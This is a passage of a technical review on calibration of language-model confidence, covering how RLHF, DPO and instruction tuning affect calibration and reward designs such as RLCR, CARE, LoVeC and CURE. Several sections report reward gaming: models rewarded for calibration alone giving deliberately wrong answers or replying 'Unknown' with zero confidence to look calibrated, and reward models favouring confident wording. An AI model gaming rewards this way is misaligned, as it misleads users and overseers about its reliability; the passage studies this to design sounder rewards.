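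There is no such procedure for checking a remembered date. A model that has stored 1554 as the start of Mary's reign will probably rely on the same memory when asked to check it. Related facts can help. If the model has also stored that Edward VI died in July 1553, that is evidence against 1554, but many details in a biography have no related facts to check them against.

Even so, recognizing a fact can be easier than recalling it. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on sentences about invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. All the models learned to tell right answers from wrong ones before they could produce the right answers, and later training on other facts eroded their ability to recognize answers less than their ability to produce them. Large commercial models showed a similar pattern with real facts. They could neither check nor recall facts with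 little coverage in the training data, could check but not recall facts with more coverage, and could do both for facts with plenty of coverage.

Basketball scores from around 2013 fell in the middle range. GPT 5.4 gave the right score for 50% of games, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If it graded 100 of its own answers at those rates, it would accept 40 of the 50 right answers and 6 of the 50 wrong ones, so 87% of the accepted answers would be right. But the researchers supplied the wrong scores in this test. A model is probably worse at rejecting its own wrong answers, because it was already inclined to give them. If GPT 5.4 rejected only half of its own errors, it would accept 25 of them, and 62% of the accepted answers would be right.

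Other results from the same study support this concern. When the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new version, the retrained models produced the new answer but accepted both the old answer and the new one. With real music charts, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the position a week earlier or later. More reasoning effort didn't improve overall checking accuracy, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements.

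## Before-and-after studies of preference tuning and calibration

Most of the models in these tests had gone through preference tuning, which may explain some of their overconfidence. The best-known evidence is a pair of graphs in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI recorded the probability that GPT-4 gave to each of the answers A, B, C and D on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The ECE was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training, which included RLHF.

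An ECE of 0.074 indicates worse calibration than the small number suggests, because the calculation includes all four options, three of which are always wrong. GPT-4 answered about 85.5% of MMLU questions correctly. If it had given its chosen letter a probability of 1 every time, its confidence would have been too high by an average of 0.145 on that letter and too low by a total of 0.145 on the other three. The ECE would then be 0.29/4, or about 0.073. If the selected questions were about as hard as the rest, GPT-4 after post-training was, by this measure, about as poorly calibrated as an equally accurate model that was certain of every answer.

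The graphs cover only single-letter answers, and they don't show which part of post-training harmed calibration. Developers usually start with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses to instructions. They then apply preference tuning. Comparing the pretrained model with the finished one measures the combined effect of both stages.

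### Why pretraining favours calibration

Kalai and colleagues argued that pretraining tends to correct miscalibration because adjusting the model's probabilities would lower its loss, the penalty for poor predictions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, apply a similar argument to the meaning of whole answers. If a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer to each of many questions but is right on only 60% of them, it could easily lower its loss by moving some probability to other answers. The argument requires that the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove parts of the argument and treat the rest as a conjecture.

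Their experimental results are consistent with it. They sampled answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Pretrained models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they wrote out their reasoning first. Models after post-training were not reliably calibrated in any format. In a comparison of Mistral-7B at different training stages, the DPO version was clearly miscalibrated. Preference tuning uses a different loss from pretraining, so a model can be badly calibrated even when there is no easy way left to improve that loss.

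### How reward models favour confident wording

In RLHF, the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether stating high confidence raises the score by itself. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the responses in RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a better and a worse response. The number was random, between 7 and 10 for high confidence and between 0 and 3 for low.

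Reward models consistently scored the more confident of two copies of the same response higher, even if the response was the worse one of its pair. When the worse response stated high confidence as a number and the better one stated low confidence, the reward models chose the worse response much more often than they did without the numbers. A DPO model, whose probabilities can also be used to score responses, showed the same bias.

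Rewarding high stated confidence equally for right and wrong answers damages self-grading. Suppose a right answer gets one point more than a wrong answer, and "Confidence: 9" adds half a point to either. The model scores highest by writing 9 every time. Its stated confidence then gives no information about which answers are right, which worsens both calibration and discrimination.

Leng and colleagues then compared models before and after training with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual algorithm for RLHF. They report that PPO made calibration worse. But when they tested Llama-3-8B on six sets of questions, once with direct answers and once with written-out reasoning, ECE fell in nine of the twelve comparisons.

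The ECE probably fell because accuracy rose. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy with written-out reasoning rose from 54.8% to 73.9%, while ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If a model is overconfident at every level, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, which puts average confidence at 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after. The same calculation shows average confidence rising in all twelve comparisons, by between 0.2 and 2.3 percentage points. So PPO made the model state slightly more confidence, but accuracy usually rose by more. The model's AUROC on GSM8K was 0.51 before PPO and 0.52 after, so its ratings barely separated correct answers from incorrect ones in either case.

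This version of PPO never asked the model for a confidence score during training, so the reward model's bias had little opportunity to affect those scores. In another run, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one, and ECE rose above its pre-PPO level in nine of the twelve comparisons. AUROC for direct answers fell from between 0.52 and 0.61 before training to between 0.50 and 0.52 after it. This second run is stronger evidence for the mechanism than the ordinary run, because the damage appeared when the model could earn reward by expressing high confidence.

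### How DPO widens probability gaps

DPO's loss also contains nothing about correctness. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$. The slope of the loss is $-\sigma(-m)$, which is always negative, so every example pushes $m$ upwards. The push weakens as $m$ grows but never stops. The push would be the same if the chosen response were false and the rejected one true.

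People don't always agree, so suppose that they prefer $y_w$ in a share $p$ of comparisons. The average loss is then lowest when $\sigma(m)=p$, which means that

$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A typical value of $\beta$ is 0.1, so the exponent is 10. If two responses start out equally likely and 60% of people prefer one of them, the ratio of their probabilities becomes $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, which gives the preferred response 98% of their combined probability. Training that fits the preferences perfectly therefore turns a mild preference, perhaps about style, into near certainty. When each pair appears with only one verdict, $p is effectively 1$ and the ratio can keep growing until training ends.

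*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) calls this preference collapse and argues that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter whether or not it is right. The paper's measurements clearly show the overconfidence but don't prove that preferences between long responses caused it.

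In a long text, the preference also applies to the whole response. If people prefer a lively biography of Mary I that wrongly dates the start of her reign to July 1554, DPO raises the probability of that error along with that of the eleven true claims. But DPO can also be used with preferences based on accuracy. CURE uses correctness labels to choose the preferred response when it trains a model with DPO to express claim-level confidence.

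### Evidence that instruction tuning does the damage

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured calibration separately at each stage and reached a different conclusion. They tuned the pretrained LLaMA-7B on instructions for three epochs (passes through the data), then applied PPO. They read confidence from token probabilities in three tasks: predicting a random token in ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name or other entity in a Wikipedia passage, and choosing an answer on MMLU.

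Instruction tuning generally raised expected calibration error (ECE), and further epochs raised it more. The increase was largest with Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and responses generated by an OpenAI model, and smaller with OpenAssistant, a more varied collection written by volunteers. On MMLU, one epoch of OpenAssistant improved calibration, but later epochs reversed the improvement. Three epochs of PPO after Alpaca tuning did not raise ECE significantly further.

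*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) supports the first half of this result, since instruction tuning made several models overconfident on MMLU. The paper also describes a partial remedy, label smoothing, which trains the model to give slightly less than full probability to each token in the example response. This reduced calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy.

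The second half, that PPO adds little harm, is less secure. Zhu and colleagues ran PPO with LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. In their experiments, LoRA also greatly reduced the damage from instruction tuning, with ECE often changing by only about 0.001 between epochs. Because they compared full instruction tuning with PPO using LoRA, PPO's smaller effect may come partly from LoRA. Their preference data also came from GPT-4's rankings of responses, not from human judgments.

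### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they used different starting points. OpenAI started from a pretrained model, whereas Leng and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of PPO on models that had already been instruction-tuned and might already have been overconfident.

The studies also measure confidence differently. Leng and colleagues found a bias in models' written statements of confidence, which Zhu and colleagues never asked for. A model could learn to write "Confidence: 9" after every answer while the probabilities it assigns to A, B, C and D hardly change. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither shows what happens to the other measure.

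Even the name of a training stage can mislead. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B on the same data in three ways: with instruction tuning, with DPO, and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method related to PPO. The model had already gone through reinforcement learning. They averaged the results over seven sets of questions, using the probability of the chosen label for four of them and the model's "yes" or "no" verdict on its own answer for the others:

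| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Instruction tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Instruction tuning improved calibration in the study by Xie and colleagues but worsened it in the study by Zhu and colleagues. The training examples used by Xie and colleagues included questions about whether an answer was correct, so the model practised the same kind of judgment that the test measured. A model doesn't get this practice from imitating Alpaca's responses.

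Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO degraded the model's confidence. Their figures show this only for DPO's discrimination, since both methods lowered ECE and GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged. They attribute the lower ECE to better accuracy. That fits GRPO, which raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and lowered ECE by 2.8, but DPO lowered ECE by 4.6 points while raising accuracy by only 3.1. The experiment does show that the loss matters even with the same training data, since DPO lowered AUROC on GSM8K from 0.773 to 0.629 while instruction tuning raised it to 0.897.

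Preference tuning can also affect the consistency score, because it makes a model's answers more alike. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from Mistral-7B before tuning, after instruction tuning, and again after DPO. A program grouped answers that shared most of their words. The average number of groups fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after instruction tuning and to 8.01 after DPO. The paper calls DPO the main cause, because the share of questions for which all ten answers fell into a single group rose from 0% to 1.5% after instruction tuning and to 4% after DPO. But the increase after DPO is only from three questions to eight, and the two stages reduced the average number of groups by almost the same amount. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) likewise found that answers to open-ended questions were already strikingly similar after instruction tuning.

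If a model gives the same answer more often without being right more often, its consistency score becomes less calibrated. Repeating one fixed prompt may also hide some of the remaining uncertainty. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more sensitive to question wording than the pretrained version.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats the common view that instruction tuning and RLHF both harm calibration. There is good evidence that the two stages together do. It is much less certain how much of the harm comes from preference tuning alone, and the amount depends on the training data, the method and how confidence is measured.

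### Changing the reward

Leng and colleagues proposed two changes to PPO. One, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on copies of chosen and rejected responses with random confidence scores attached. The reward model learns to give a chosen response more reward when its confidence score is high, and a rejected response more reward when its confidence score is low.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward calculation. A program first removes the confidence statement and obtains the reward $\hat r$ for the answer by itself. With $\Delta$ as a running average of past rewards and $s$ as the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the model receives

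$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5)$$

A stated confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 points if an answer scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 points if it scores one point below. Neither method needs correctness labels, so the model learns to be confident in answers that the reward model scores highly. This helps only to the extent that the reward model gives higher scores to true answers.

Leng and colleagues trained the language models on 20,480 prompts. For Llama-3-8B with direct answers, the results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and TruthfulQA were:

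| Method | Test | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | CommonsenseQA | 0.173 | 0.582 | 76.4% |
| PPO-M | CommonsenseQA | 0.121 | 0.557 | 77.1% |
| PPO-C | CommonsenseQA | 0.046 | 0.584 | 77.0% |
| PPO | TruthfulQA | 0.425 | 0.544 | 46.5% |
| PPO-M | TruthfulQA | 0.399 | 0.581 | 47.0% |
| PPO-C | TruthfulQA | 0.349 | 0.486 | 44.6% |

PPO-C cut ECE by almost three quarters on CommonsenseQA, but its confidence scores became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC fell below chance. This kind of improvement might help to warn readers, but not to filter answers. General quality changed little. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Llama-3-8B scored 8.00 after PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical requests, the scores were 14.6, 14.1 and 13.7.

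CDPO applies the idea behind PPO-M to DPO. It adds two terms to the ordinary DPO loss, one favouring high confidence after chosen responses and one favouring low confidence after rejected ones. Leng and colleagues applied it to a Mistral-7B model that had already gone through DPO. For direct answers, ECE fell from 0.177 to 0.051 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.291 to 0.104 on TruthfulQA. Discrimination also improved, with AUROC rising from 0.574 to 0.617 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.573 to 0.623 on TruthfulQA. Accuracy hardly changed on CommonsenseQA and rose from 61.8% to 66.1% on TruthfulQA, and the Arena-Hard score rose from 13.4 to 15.9.

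Some of that improvement came from the additional training data, since ordinary DPO on the same data also lowered ECE, to 0.116 and 0.212. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, CDPO raised ECE for direct answers from 0.085 to 0.097, although AUROC improved from 0.581 to 0.724.

### Repairing the finished model

Xiao and colleagues start from the finished model, since the earlier versions often aren't available. Their calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) trains on multiple-choice questions with known answers and minimizes $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$, where $y$ is the correct letter. They took 3,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and MedMCQA (medicine). As a comparison, they used temperature scaling, which fits a single temperature to labelled questions. The ECE here covers only the model's chosen answer:

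| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature | ECE, CFT | Accuracy before | Accuracy, CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu (DPO) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Vicuna-7B (RLHF) | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B (DPO) | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B (DPO) | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3% | 65.1% |

CFT had little effect on preference scores. When GPT-4 compared responses from the CFT-trained models with those from the original models, the CFT versions won 46% to 62% of the time, and no model's Arena-Hard score changed by more than 0.6 points. On ARC-Challenge, a science test that Xiao and colleagues left out of the training data, ECE fell from a range of 0.085–0.133 to 0.023–0.069, though temperature scaling did slightly better for two of the models.

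CFT's advantage over temperature scaling is also limited to the probability of the model's chosen answer. Xiao and colleagues calculated a second ECE that covers the probabilities of all the options, and CFT did worse on it than temperature scaling for all four models on the main test. For Llama, the error was 0.058 with CFT and 0.034 with temperature scaling.

A second version, RCFT, also trains the model to predict the text of the questions and penalizes the gap between confidence and accuracy. It raised Llama's accuracy from 62.3% to 83.4%, with an ECE of 0.090. That is a surprisingly large gain from training on 3,000 questions, and accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose by less than two points. Near-duplicates among the training and test questions could explain why the first gain was so much larger.

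Restoring calibration may not require labelled data if the pretrained model is available. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, compared pretrained and post-trained models layer by layer on MMLU. Where both gave the same answer, their internal predictions were similar, but the post-trained model ended up more confident. Where they disagreed, their predictions diverged sharply at one intermediate layer. The method uses the pretrained model as a reference in both cases and fits one temperature to unlabelled questions. This lowered ECE from 0.108 to 0.029 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.167 to 0.024 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 0.238 to 0.052 for Gemma-3-27B.

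Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature adjustment removed most of the miscalibration in an RLHF model. The newer results suggest that rescaling can still correct much of the damage to token probabilities. Changing the temperature never changes which option ranks highest, so it doesn't correct any wrong answers.

### The closest tests to single claims

Nearly all of this evidence concerns one answer per question. OpenAI, Luo et al., and Xiao et al. graded multiple-choice letters. Leng et al., Xie et al., and Nakkiran et al. also included answers the model wrote itself, but graded each one as a whole. The entity task in Zhu et al. covered facts within longer passages but tested only the first token of each entity, and the surrounding text came from Wikipedia, not the model.

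The nearest before-and-after test of separate claims is by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They compared pretrained and finished versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. For each MMLU question, they asked about all four options in turn, so the model had to judge each proposed answer by itself. They also read the letter probabilities directly. They tested the finished models both with and without the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. Averaged over the six models, the ECE was:

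| Confidence score | Pretrained | Finished, no chat template | Finished, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probability | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Stated phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

Post-training made all four scores worse, with a smaller contribution from the chat template. Only a quarter of the options are true, so an ECE of 0.608 means the finished models gave them an average rating of about 86%. The comparison again combines instruction tuning with preference tuning.

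A low ECE before tuning can also come from scores that hardly vary, as with Grader A. P(True) from the pretrained Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.021, compared with 0.655 for the finished version with the chat template. But the pretrained model's Brier score was 0.188, almost the same as the 0.1875 it would get by giving every option a probability of 0.25, so post-training can't have removed much discrimination. The pretrained Llama 3.1 70B had a Brier score of 0.099, which requires discrimination, and the finished version with the chat template scored 0.183.

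Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also moved the proposed answer from the model's own message to the user's. Average P(True) fell by 16 percentage points, the stated percentage by 18 and the stated phrase by 27. ECE fell by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 respectively. They recommend presenting answers as the user's whenever a model has to rate them. This is easy to do and requires no training, but the test was biased towards it, because lowering every rating helps when three quarters of the options are false. In biographies like Gemini 2.5 Flash's, where most claims were correct, the same reduction could make accurate ratings too low.

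None of these studies had the same model write long answers before and after preference tuning and then measured its confidence in each claim. The public series of Mistral-7B models used in *The Alignment Tax* would allow such a test, since it includes the pretrained, instruction-tuned and DPO versions. Each version could grade the same set of claims from biographies, which would separate changes in confidence from changes in what the model writes.

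## Repairing calibration by training on correctness labels

RLHF rewards responses that people prefer, but reinforcement learning can also reward correct answers, and developers often train reasoning models this way. A program compares the final answer with a reference answer and gives one point if it is right and zero if it is wrong. Any confidence the model states doesn't affect the reward, so a model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average whether it states 30% or 99%.

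Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its stated confidence uninformative. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. It got 63.0% of the test questions right, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that stated 100% confidence in every answer would have had the same ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

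### Scoring rules as rewards

A proper scoring rule is a score that a forecaster can maximize, on average, only by stating the true probability. The Brier score gives one such reward. Let $z$ be the label (1 for right, 0 for wrong), $p$ the stated confidence and $q$ the true probability of being right. The reward is $1-(z-p)^2$, and its expected value is

$$
\begin{aligned}
E&=1-q(1-p)^2-(1-q)p^2\\
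&=1-(q-2pq+p^2)\\
&=1-q(1-q)-(p-q)^2
\end{aligned}
$$

Only the last term depends on $p$, and it is zero when $p=q$ and negative otherwise. The expected reward is therefore highest when the model states the true probability. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.79 when it states 0.7 and 0.70 when it states 1.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used a logarithmic reward instead, $\ln p$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-p)$ for a wrong one. The slope of its expected value is

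$$\frac{q}{p}-\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

which is positive when $p$ is below $q$ and negative when it is above, so the best choice is again $p=q$. The two rules differ in how they treat confident errors. If a model raises its confidence in a wrong answer from 0.9 to 0.99, it loses another 0.17 points under the Brier rule and another 2.3 under the logarithmic one. At a confidence of 1, the logarithmic penalty would be infinite, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues kept the confidence slightly away from 0 and 1 when calculating the reward.

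They trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA questions. The model first answered, and then stated a confidence from 0 to 10. Training changed only how it chose the confidence, so accuracy stayed at 63.1%. These were the results:

| Confidence score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Separate classifier | 0.019 | 0.817 |
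| Stated, after training | 0.023 | 0.859 |

The separate classifier takes the model's internal activations as input and is also trained on correctness labels. PPO-M and PPO-C, the two changes to RLHF which don't use these labels, had AUROCs of only 0.527 and 0.544 on the same test.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tried questions with several correct answers, where the model gave each answer its own confidence. This is closer to grading separate claims, and it was harder. Training cut the ECE from 0.532 to 0.082 and raised the AUROC from 0.605 to 0.695. (Another table in the paper gives 0.106 and 0.727 for what appears to be the same setting.)

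### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

A calibration reward alone can favor deliberately wrong answers if the model also chooses what to answer. For an answer with probability $q$ of being right, the expected Brier reward at the best possible confidence $p$ is $1-q(1-q)$. An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore earns 0.76 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 1. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the answer before training the confidence.

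Damani and colleagues instead added a point for being right. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), uses

$$R=z-(z-p)^2$$

If the model states its true probability $q$ of being right, its expected reward is $q-q(1-q)=q^2$. This rises with $q$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability.

The training algorithm was GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Each response contained reasoning, an answer, an analysis of the model's uncertainty and a confidence. To vary the difficulty, the researchers removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each HotpotQA question. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions:

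| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy, but its confidence scores were only modestly good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Since 62.1% of its answers were right, giving every answer a confidence of 0.621 would produce a Brier score of 0.235. RLCR's score was 0.21, only about a tenth lower.

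The new reward mattered more than the written analysis of uncertainty. Without the analysis, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA. The model trained only for correctness still had an ECE of 0.34 when Damani and colleagues asked it to write the same kind of analysis. In a separate experiment on mathematics, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for ordinary training, and accuracy was almost the same (72.7% and 72.9%).

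### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that to encourage both correct answers and accurate confidence, a reward must be a proper scoring rule and must never give a right answer less than a wrong one at the same stated confidence. RLCR's reward meets the second condition, but doubling its calibration term would break it. At a stated confidence of 0.1, a right answer would then earn −0.62 and a wrong one −0.02.

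With the doubled term, the expected reward for an honestly graded answer is $q(2q-1)$, which is negative whenever $q$, the chance of being right, is below 0.5. On such questions, a model gets a higher expected reward by giving a wrong answer with a confidence near 0. If the logarithmic rule replaces the Brier term, the same is true whenever $q$ is below about 0.65.

Tan and colleagues tested whether models learn to exploit this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, and measured accuracy by difficulty:

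| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier term only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithm | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Rewarding calibration alone lowered accuracy, as the theory predicts. The doubled Brier term reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, where not answering more often earns a higher reward. Some of the models stopped giving answers and replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which would have made them look well calibrated.

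The theory doesn't predict every result. On one set of mathematics problems, doubling the Brier term drove accuracy to almost zero at every difficulty level, while on another it barely changed accuracy. One of the rewards that met the conditions still cut accuracy on the easy problems in the first set from 53.1% to 33.1%. Scaling down the logarithmic term prevented the collapse, so that rule is usable with a small enough weight.

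Even with a sound reward, developers can choose which errors to tolerate. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others that do the opposite. The trained models generally leaned in the intended direction. A developer who will use a model's scores to warn readers about drug doses might prefer one that is slightly underconfident.

### Comparing confidence across questions

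A reward can produce good calibration without making scores useful for strict filtering. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, measured coverage at 5% risk, which is the largest share of answers that a threshold can accept while at most 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. On mathematics, RLCR's coverage averaged 0.8%, although 73.1% of its answers were right. Its confidence scores took only a few round values, such as 0.8 and 0.9. If more than 5% of the answers with the highest score are wrong, no threshold can meet the limit.

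Their method, CARE, rewards each confidence according to how it compares with others. It pools 384 answers, 32 for each of 12 questions, and uses their correctness labels to find the threshold $\tau$ that accepts the most answers at a given error limit. A right answer with confidence $c$ then earns

$$\operatorname{sign}(c-\tau)\,|c-\tau|^k$$

and a wrong one earns the negative of this, with $k$ a constant. If $\tau$ is 0.5 and $k$ is 2, a right answer gains 0.04 points at a confidence of 0.7 and loses 0.04 at 0.3. The method repeats this for several error limits. It also keeps the rewards for correctness and calibration, and adds two more for using varied confidence values.

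For Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, coverage at 5% risk rose to 42.4%, with the same accuracy as RLCR. Removing the comparison with other answers reduced this coverage to 16.3%, while removing the Brier term reduced it only to 40.3%. After training on HotpotQA, coverage was 74.7% on HotpotQA, compared with 34.7% for RLCR, and averaged 23.6% on six other question sets, compared with 12.3%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* also found that stated confidence tends to cluster on a few values after reinforcement learning, and reduced this clustering by adding a supervised training stage beforehand.

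The jump from 0.8% to 42.4% probably overstates how much the ranking improved, because coverage at a strict limit can change abruptly when a few confident errors change rank. The average error rate over all thresholds fell less sharply, from 19.3% to 12.5%. The reported coverage also uses the threshold that works best on the test answers. A user would have to choose a threshold in advance, using other labelled answers, and might do worse. The method helped a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B, much less on mathematics, where coverage at 5% risk rose from 0% to 0.7%.

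### A confidence score after every sentence

All of these methods give a confidence for one answer or one item in a list. In *LoVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a longer response. They trained on subjects from WildHallu, the collection drawn from real chatbot conversations. A checker compared each sentence with Wikipedia or search results and gave it a factuality score from 0 to 10, so a sentence could count as partly true.

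They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correctly scored responses, then tried two ways of training further. In the DPO version, the chosen and rejected responses contained the same sentences, but the chosen response had scores from GPT-4o, which acted as the checker, and the rejected one had randomly selected wrong scores. In the GRPO version, the model wrote its own sentences and scores and received a logarithmic reward for matching a checker, which was a copy of the model with access to the evidence.

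The table shows results for Llama-3-8B when it graded fixed biographies, which it had not seen in training. Because the labels are scores and not simply true or false, the calibration error is a variant of ECE. The rank correlation measures how well the order of the confidence scores matches the order of the factuality scores, with 1 as perfect agreement:

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | Rank correlation |
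|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.212 | 0.253 | 0.108 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.203 | 0.265 | 0.588 |
| LUQ, a refined agreement method | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.638 |
| SFT only | 0.166 | 0.258 | 0.560 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.085 | 0.042 | 0.647 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 0.090 | 0.073 | 0.656 |

LoVeC greatly improved calibration but ranked sentences hardly better than LUQ. It is also faster, by about 20 times in a test with another model, because LUQ needs many samples of each response. The two methods make partly different mistakes, and combining them raised the rank correlation by about 0.05.

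The GRPO version could have earned its confidence reward by writing false sentences and giving them a confidence score of 0. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this, since response length and factual accuracy stayed about the same. They also included smaller rewards for informativeness and format, and trained for only one pass through the data after the supervised stage.

Like any score for a whole sentence, LoVeC's can't show which claim in the sentence is doubtful.

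### CURE trains confidence claim by claim

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained models to grade separate claims using a method called CURE. The model first reasons about what it knows and where it is unsure, then lists atomic claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. For Mary I, the list might include "Henry VIII was her father" at 0.95 and "Her reign began in July 1554" at 0.3. A program drops claims with confidence below a threshold, and the model writes the final answer from the rest, with the confidence beside each claim.

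Training has three stages:

1. **Format.** The researchers prompt the model with examples to produce responses in the new format, and VeriScore labels the claims using web searches. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, then corrects the confidences and the reasoning about them. It gives supported claims more than 0.8, inconclusive ones about 0.5 and unsupported ones a value near 0. The model learns to imitate the corrected responses. A round of GRPO then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the reasoning.
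2. **Calibration.** The model writes new responses, VeriScore labels the claims, and the larger model again corrects the confidences without changing the claims. DPO treats the corrected version as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one.
3. **Factual accuracy.** GRPO gives each response the sum of $z-0.6$ over its claims, or −1 if it breaks the format or relevance rules. The training signal applies only to the words of the claims, so it doesn't directly reward changes to the confidence numbers.

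The constant 0.6 discourages padding. A true claim earns 0.4 points and a false one loses 0.6, so adding a claim raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. The relevance check also matters, because without it a model could raise its reward with true but irrelevant filler. Amatya and colleagues found this problem in another method, FactGRPO, which rewarded true claims equally whether or not they addressed the prompt. In every method they tested that gave long responses, about two fifths of those responses contained such filler.

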